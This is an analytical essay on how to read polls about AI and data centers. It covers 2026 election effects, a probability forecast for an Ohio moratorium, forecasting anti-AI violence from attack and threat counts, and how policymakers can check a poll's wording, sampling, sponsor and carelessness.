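Most moratoriums must pass a legislature, so it matters whether politicians lose their jobs over data centers. The evidence from November seems contradictory. More than half of voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Mills reports that in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called data centers the country's most important issue.

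These results can all be true, because a voter can call ten things a major factor but name only one as the most important. The exit poll also mentioned data centers by name, which tends to raise the share of people who call an issue important. Neither question measures how many people would have voted differently if data centers had not been an issue.

The election results don't settle it either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were AI "boosters". But Republicans in general lean towards the industry on data centers and were losing seats for many reasons, so the count means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans,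 according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this is because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to set themselves apart.

CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Forecasters should therefore expect opposition to data centers to be much more reliable at passing a ballot measure than at electing a candidate.

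Politicians may respond anyway. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen either governor's private polls.

### A probability for Ohio

The best starting point is how often states that considered a data center moratorium adopted one. Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) counted 14 states that had considered one by June 2026. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, on data centers of more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. If both were among the 14, the adoption rate is 14%.

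If the forecasting question requires a law passed by the legislature, a pause ordered by a governor or an agency would not count. The question should also specify whether a moratorium on only the largest data centers would count.

Several facts about Ohio raise the estimate. The new governor ran on a hard line against data centers, their opponents won all 21 of the state's local contests in November, and legislators will have all of 2027 to act. Other facts lower it. The legislature must pass a bill before the governor can sign it, and Republican voters are less hostile to data centers than Democrats are. In Change Research's April poll, 53% to 55% of Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 73% to 76% of Democrats. The Washington Examiner reports that opposition in Politico's polls has also grown faster among Democrats. Suppose these facts roughly cancel, and the chance that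 Ohio adopts a moratorium through its government is 15%.

Ohio citizens can also put a law on the ballot themselves by collecting enough signatures. Suppose the chance that a moratorium qualifies for the November 2027 ballot is 10%. With a four-in-five chance of passing, this route adds 8%. The chance that at least one route succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.22

or 22%, if the two routes are independent.

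The 15% and the 10% are guesses, and different inputs would change the forecast. If Bowling Green's poll had found 61% support instead of 71%, the expected vote would be 48%, the measure would pass about two times in five, and the overall forecast would fall to 18% or 19%. If the chance of government action were 30% instead of 15%, the forecast would rise to 36%. A forecaster would learn less from another poll of Ohioans than from finding out who controls the legislature, whether anyone has introduced a bill and how many signatures a petition has. Polls should matter mainly through their effect on legislators, so a continued rise in the Annenberg or Politico series would be a reason to raise the 15%.

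### Forecasting attacks

Polls are far less useful for forecasting attacks on people or data centers. If 1% of the about 270 million American adults approve of such attacks, that is 2.7 million people, but only a handful are known to have carried out attacks over AI in 2026. If approval doubled to 2%, attacks would double only if the new approvers were as likely to attack as the old ones. People who come to approve as the view spreads are probably less likely to attack than those who approved when hardly anyone else did.

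A poll is also very unlikely to include anyone seriously prepared to attack someone over AI. If there were 500 such Americans, a random sample of 1,000 adults would have about a 1 in 540 chance of including at least one of them.

Counts of past attacks are a better basis for forecasting attacks. There were two in April 2026, on the homes of an Indianapolis councilman and OpenAI's chief executive. A forecaster who found no others in a year would start with a rate of two a year. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−rate), or 86% for a rate of two. But two events are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 a year, which puts the chance between 21% and more than 99%. The two attacks also came four days apart. If one attack makes another more likely, attacks will cluster, and years without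 attacks will be more common than the model predicts.

Threats are more frequent than attacks, so changes in them show up sooner. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, had recorded at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centers in the year to April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. A count this small can easily double by chance. If the underlying rate stayed the same and there were 18 cases over two years, a rise at least as large as six to 12 would happen about one time in eight. With 26 cases, a rise at least as large as six to 20 would happen about one time in 200.

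Arrests and charges add information about how far people went and what they meant to do, but they depend on police effort and often come months later. Threat counts rise when officials become more willing to report them. If threats, arrests and attacks all rise together, better reporting is a less likely explanation. Local decisions also help predict where trouble might occur, as the Indianapolis shooting suggests.

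The main objection to setting polls aside is that broad approval of violence may embolden attackers. Someone who expects admiration may be more willing to act, and sympathetic friends may be less willing to call the police. University of Chicago political scientist Robert Pape has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations, which he calls "the slippery slope of violence" in the Philadelphia Inquirer article. There is some evidence from other countries. Economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared opinion polls in 19 countries in the Middle East and North Africa with records of international terrorism. They found that when a larger share of a country's public disapproved of another country's leaders, people from the first country carried out more attacks on the second.

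That study, though, measured dislike of foreign leaders, not approval of violence. It also can't show that the dislike led to the attacks, since a conflict between two countries could cause both. American history gives evidence against the objection. Gallup found the same tolerance of political violence in 1970 and 1995, yet political bombings were far more common in the early 1970s than in the mid-1990s. A strong link between approval and attacks should have been visible even with the changes in Gallup's wording.

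Someone who expects AI to end humanity, as the man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive apparently did, may not care whether the public approves of violence. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, said in an interview quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that some people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. If so, an attacker's own beliefs matter more than the share of the public that would approve.

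Approval of attacks could still have some effect on how many occur. If support for attacks over AI tripled on a probability panel that kept its question unchanged, a forecaster could reasonably raise the expected number of attacks by perhaps a fifth. A tripling of recorded threats should raise the forecast by much more.

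## What should policymakers ask before they act on a poll?

In November 2025, TechNet (2025), a lobbying group for technology companies, polled 1,978 people and found that 71% preferred one national AI policy to a separate policy in each state. A month later, voters favored letting states pass their own AI rules by two to one, according to *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies. A member of Congress deciding whether to override state AI laws could quote either poll.

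Before relying on a poll, a policymaker should find out what respondents read, how the pollster recruited them, who paid for the poll, how the pollster handled careless answers, whether the view is common or rare, and whether another pollster has found the same thing with different wording. These questions are roughly in order of importance, judging by how much each factor has changed results on AI.

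### What respondents read

Policymakers should first ask how the questions were worded, because wording has the largest effects. Describing a data center as near the respondent's home instead of "across the country" raised opposition by 20 points, and adding guardrails to the description lowered it by 19.

TechNet's respondents could choose a national policy or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". The two shares total 100%, so "don't know" was apparently not an option, although 12% had chosen it on the question just before. Neither option mentioned that Congress might stop states from regulating AI. A person who wants strict federal rules but also wants states to be free to go further would pick the national policy and still oppose overriding state laws.

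Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* has the opposite slant. The group, which campaigns on children's use of media, reports that 70% of voters said Congress should not block state AI laws "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". The statement gives a reason for only one side.

Policymakers should give a poll result little weight, however large the percentage, if the question doesn't describe the choice they face. Before a vote on overriding state laws, for example, a useful question would specify what states could no longer do and what federal rules, if any, would replace theirs.

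News reports often leave out a poll's wording. The minimum that ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, sets for published results covers the research company, sponsor, population, sample size, method of interview and dates, but not the wording. Pollsters who follow *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publish the exact question when they release a result, along with any earlier material that might have influenced the answers.

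### How the pollster recruited them

Pew's benchmark test found average errors of 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for probability panels. That difference shouldn't change a decision that rests on a 65% majority. But opt-in errors were much larger for young and Hispanic adults, so the type of sample should affect decisions that rest on results for those groups. A policymaker who sees a startling opt-in figure for people under 30 should wait for a probability sample.

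Local officials should first ask whether the poll included anyone they represent. A national poll of 1,000 people probably includes nobody from a county of 100,000 adults.

Policymakers can also ask whether the respondents were people, because some researchers now use AI to generate the answers of imaginary respondents. Under AAPOR's code, as amended by its members in June 2026, nobody should call such data a poll or a survey, and anyone who mixes it with human answers must say so.

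### Who paid

All of the sponsors in the dispute over state AI laws published results that suited them. This is probably more because they chose the questions and which results to publish than because respondents knew who the sponsor was. Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014), in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, note that telling people a survey's topic or sponsor often has quite modest effects.

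In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues (2022) had 375 participants vote in repeated mock elections. Some participants saw only polls in which one particular candidate was ahead. That candidate won more often than in elections with unbiased polls, and the advantage lasted even after 18 rounds, which gave voters plenty of chances to notice the bias. Legislators who see only the polls that lobbyists send them are in a similar position.

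When a poll's sponsor has a stake in the result, policymakers have reason to ask for the full questionnaire and all the results, including the unpublished ones, but not to dismiss the poll. The AI Policy Institute and the Institute for Family Studies both campaign for regulation, yet their figures of 65% for mandatory government review and 62% for letting states regulate are close to what neutral pollsters find on regulation in general. A result that hurts its sponsor deserves extra weight. For example, ITIF's president wants more data centers, but ITIF published a poll in which data centers were the least popular of ten kinds of development.

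AAPOR's code requires pollsters to name a poll's sponsor and, if different, the original source of the money. Policymakers should not use a poll if the pollster won't say who paid for it.

### Careless answers and rare views

Pollsters who follow the code also describe their checks for careless respondents, bots and duplicate interviews, or state that they made none. The quality of the checks matters too. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, a February 2026 survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, the AI Policy Institute weighted respondents partly by whether they had passed attention checks. That is better than not checking, but in Pew's research 84% of bogus respondents passed an attention check.

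A policymaker can mostly ignore this problem, and several others, when a view is common. Pew Research Center calculated how answers to 48 questions on issues such as energy and social welfare would change if its polls had underrepresented Republicans as badly as some 2020 election polls did. The answers would have moved by less than one percentage point on average and by three at most.

When fewer than about one in ten people hold a view, careless answers matter as much as question wording. Careless answers alone can inflate estimates of support for political violence by more than 40%, according to a 2023 States United report cited by More in Common, a nonprofit that studies political division. A policymaker should ask what share of the same respondents claimed something impossible. If 5% approve of arson and 4% say they have visited the International Space Station, the poll is not a reason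 to act.

### A second pollster

Repeated polls by the same sponsor are weak confirmation of a result. The Institute for Family Studies says in *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* that its three surveys firmly establish how unpopular it would be for Congress to block state AI laws. (The NDAA is the annual defense bill, to which supporters of the block had hoped to attach it.) The institute designed all three surveys, so any slant in its approach could affect each of them. Polls by the Tech Oversight Project and the AI Policy Institute found similar opposition, with 16% in the latter willing to bar states from regulating AI, but those groups also favor regulation. Most people probably do oppose the block, though three to one may be too high. A poll by a news organization or a university that described both sides of the choice would be better evidence than a fourth survey by the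 institute.

### Two claims

Politicians often hear that the public wants AI regulated more and that many young people condone violence, but only one of these claims passes the same checks.

| Check | "The public wants AI regulated more" | "Many young people condone violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | About two-thirds say the government does too little (Ipsos, Annenberg) | 39% accept political violence in at least one of five circumstances (Harvard) |
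| Recruitment | Annenberg used a probability panel | Opt-in samples have overstated extreme views among under-30s as much as sevenfold |
| Sponsor | News organizations, a university center and campaign groups | A university institute |
| Careless answers | If 6% were careless, they could lower a figure of 68% by 4 points at most | Could account for most of the support for a specific crime |
| Common or rare | Common | Common for vague violence, 1% to 5% of adults for killing |
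| Other pollsters | 60% in Navigator's poll | 16% of all adults in Gallup's, on a vaguer question |

Legislators can treat the first claim as settled. Fox News found something similar using both live telephone interviews and online answers, and the voters it polled ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. But the claim doesn't show which rules people want or what they would give up to get them. To justify choosing one bill over another, legislators would need a poll question that asked people to weigh a particular rule against its drawbacks.

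The question wording doesn't support the second claim, because Harvard's 39% comes mostly from the item about a government that violates individual rights. Gallup does find that adults under 30 have become more accepting of political violence, so there may be a real change to watch, but none of these polls asked about attacks over AI. The decision should change if a probability poll found that, say, 10% of under-30s approved of a specific serious crime, hardly any of them claimed impossible things, and a second pollster got a similar result.

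### Dismissing discontent or overreacting

A policymaker who has learned how polls go wrong may use that knowledge selectively. Experiments in *All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (Madson and Hillygus, 2019) found that people judge a poll's credibility partly by whether they like its result. Every poll has faults, so an official who wants a data center built will easily find some in a poll that shows opposition.

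Officials who ignored opposition to data centers because polls disagreed about its level were wrong. Pollsters' results varied widely in early 2026, but by the summer, 44% of respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they strongly opposed a data center in their area, and support had fallen from 21% to 14% since the spring. In November, voters sided with opponents of development in 40 of 41 local measures.

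Policymakers could also make the opposite mistake and respond to an inflated figure on violence with surveillance. Suppose 1% of adults, or 2.7 million people, approve of attacks over AI, and 500 of them are seriously prepared to carry one out. Even if the police could identify everyone who approves, they would have to watch 5,400 people for every potential attacker. Nearly all the people under surveillance would have done nothing illegal. Groups that oppose data centers peacefully would be an obvious target, and their members would have good reason to stop attending meetings and answering surveys honestly.

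Whether it is worse to dismiss a poll or overreact to it depends on the claim. On regulation and data centers, many polls and actual votes agree, so dismissal is the bigger danger. On violence, the popular figures are several times too high, so overreaction is the bigger danger. Officials should still take the threat of violence seriously. The Week's *Republicans and Democrats vastly overestimate how much the other side supports political* reports that Sean Westwood's team, which found very low support for violence, still thought vigilance necessary. Officials should base security decisions on threats and attacks. Protecting a councilman after someone shoots at his home is justified whether 1% or 10% of the public approves of the shooting.

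### What a published figure does to its readers

Publishing a figure on support for violence can affect that support, because people judge what is acceptable partly by what they think others accept. People may also support violence because they expect the other side to use it first.

Americans overestimate their opponents' support for political violence. In July 2024, just after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump, More in Common asked Democrats how many Republicans would agree that "violence against Democrats is now justified". They guessed 47%, but only 13% of Republicans agreed. The group also cites the Polarization Research Lab, which asked about a man who threw rocks at opposing protesters. Only 3.5% of Democrats and 2.4% of Republicans supported him, but about four in ten in each party thought the other side would.

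Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, tested whether people support violence less after learning how much the other side really supports it. Across studies with 4,741 people, partisans' guesses about the other side were 245% to 442% too high. If their opponents' real score was 10 on a 100-point scale of support, they would have guessed between 35 and 54. The researchers then showed a random group the real answers next to their own guesses. Support for violence was 34% lower in that group than among people who saw no correction. In another experiment, willingness to take part in violence was 44% lower, and an effect was still detectable about a month later. The first experiment included only strong partisans, according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab.

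Later work has made the remedy look weaker. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. Without treatment, average support for partisan violence was 10.8 on a 100-point scale. A video of people discovering that the other party was less extreme than they had thought lowered it by 2.8 points, and correcting participants' beliefs about the other party's support for undemocratic acts lowered it by 1.6. About half of the effect on support for violence remained after two weeks.

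Corrections also work poorly when people dispute them. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman, 2022) randomly assigned 1,384 partisans to four groups. Average support for violence was 14.9 in the group that got no correction and 9.0 in the group that got a correction like the one Mernyk and colleagues used. Another group got the correction plus a short paragraph saying that polls can be unreliable and had performed badly in 2020. Support in that group was 14.5, so almost all of the benefit disappeared. Adding an unflattering story about the other party had nearly the same effect. A government that published an accurate, low figure should expect its critics to do both.

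Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are more doubtful still. They followed 9,810 people and found that beliefs about the other party changed so much over time that the changes would probably outweigh any correction within a month. They also judged the evidence from 67 earlier statistical tests to be weak, and found no consistent effect of corrections in new experiments with 2,846 people. Those experiments corrected beliefs about opponents' demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but not beliefs about violence, so they don't directly contradict Mernyk and colleagues. Unstable beliefs are still a problem for the theory, since someone who guesses 47% may have no idea and choose a number near the middle.

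An accurate figure is worth publishing for its accuracy, but any calming effect is likely to be small and brief. For young readers, *39% of young Americans accept political violence* describes their own generation. Experiments by You and Lee, summarized in *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, found that correcting exaggerated beliefs about one's own side also reduced support for partisan violence. Corrections could help elected officials too. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on 534 state legislators, who were already less supportive of partisan violence than the public.

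No experiment described here directly tested whether an inflated figure makes violence more acceptable. Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence* argues that extremists may take such figures as a sign of wide support. In Druckman's study, people who saw both an alarming story and the correction were no more supportive than those who saw neither. A headline figure of 39% is also close to what partisans already assume, so it may mainly confirm their overestimate. But most people have probably never guessed how many others approve of attacks over AI, so a first, inflated number might have more influence there.

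Alarming images carry a clearer risk. One of the 25 treatments was a video of unrest and police repression in collapsing democracies, ending with the Capitol riot. It raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Attention to an attacker may also raise support for violence. *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that found an increase in Democrats' support after the arrest of the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Officials who warn the public about anti-AI violence should describe the crime and how few people support it, and leave out dramatic footage and admiring posts about the suspect.

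### A survey worth paying for

A government that wants to know whether the backlash is growing could commission its own survey. The closest existing model is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked a probability panel the same AI questions in the spring and summer of 2026 and published the wording and full range of answers from both rounds side by side.

A useful survey would have to be larger than that. Suppose the government wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of five points between one quarter and the next. The number of interviews needed each quarter is

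n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d² × design effect

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *d* is the change to detect, 1.96 is the usual multiplier for the margin of error, and 0.84 is the multiplier for an 80% chance of detection. For an evenly split question, p is 0.5 and d is 0.05, which gives 1,568. Multiplying by a typical panel's design effect of 1.8 gives about 2,800 interviews a quarter. A survey of Annenberg's size, about 1,320, would miss a real five-point change about half the time.

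The questionnaire would start with a block of questions that never changes, asking separately about feelings toward AI, worry, support for restrictions and willingness to act. Each question would offer equal numbers of answers on both sides and a "not sure" option. Split-sample tests of new wording would come at the end, where they can't influence the main questions.

Questions on violence would name specific acts of varying seriousness, such as damaging equipment at an empty data center site, threatening an official who approved one, or setting fire to an occupied office. Westwood's team recommends this, along with a comparison with support for violence in general, so a random half of respondents would judge the same acts with no political motive. Half of all respondents would see "acceptable" as the first answer, and the other half would see "unacceptable" first. The list of actions respondents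 can report having taken would include an impossible one, such as testifying before a federal data center court, to show how many respondents were careless.

Even 2,800 interviews may be too few to detect a change in a rare view. If approval of arson rose from 1% to 2%, the survey would detect the change about six times in ten. Only about 560 respondents would be under 30, so a change among them would have to reach 8 points to exceed the margin of error. Combining each year's four quarterly surveys and comparing years would help with both problems.

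People may not tell the government that they approve of a crime. An independent research institute should therefore conduct the interviews and keep names and addresses from the government. AAPOR's code forbids lying to respondents about who is paying for the poll, but it lets interviewers decline to say if naming the sponsor could bias the results. The institute would name the government as the sponsor when it published the findings. Publication dates should be fixed a year ahead so that no minister can hold back a quarter's results.
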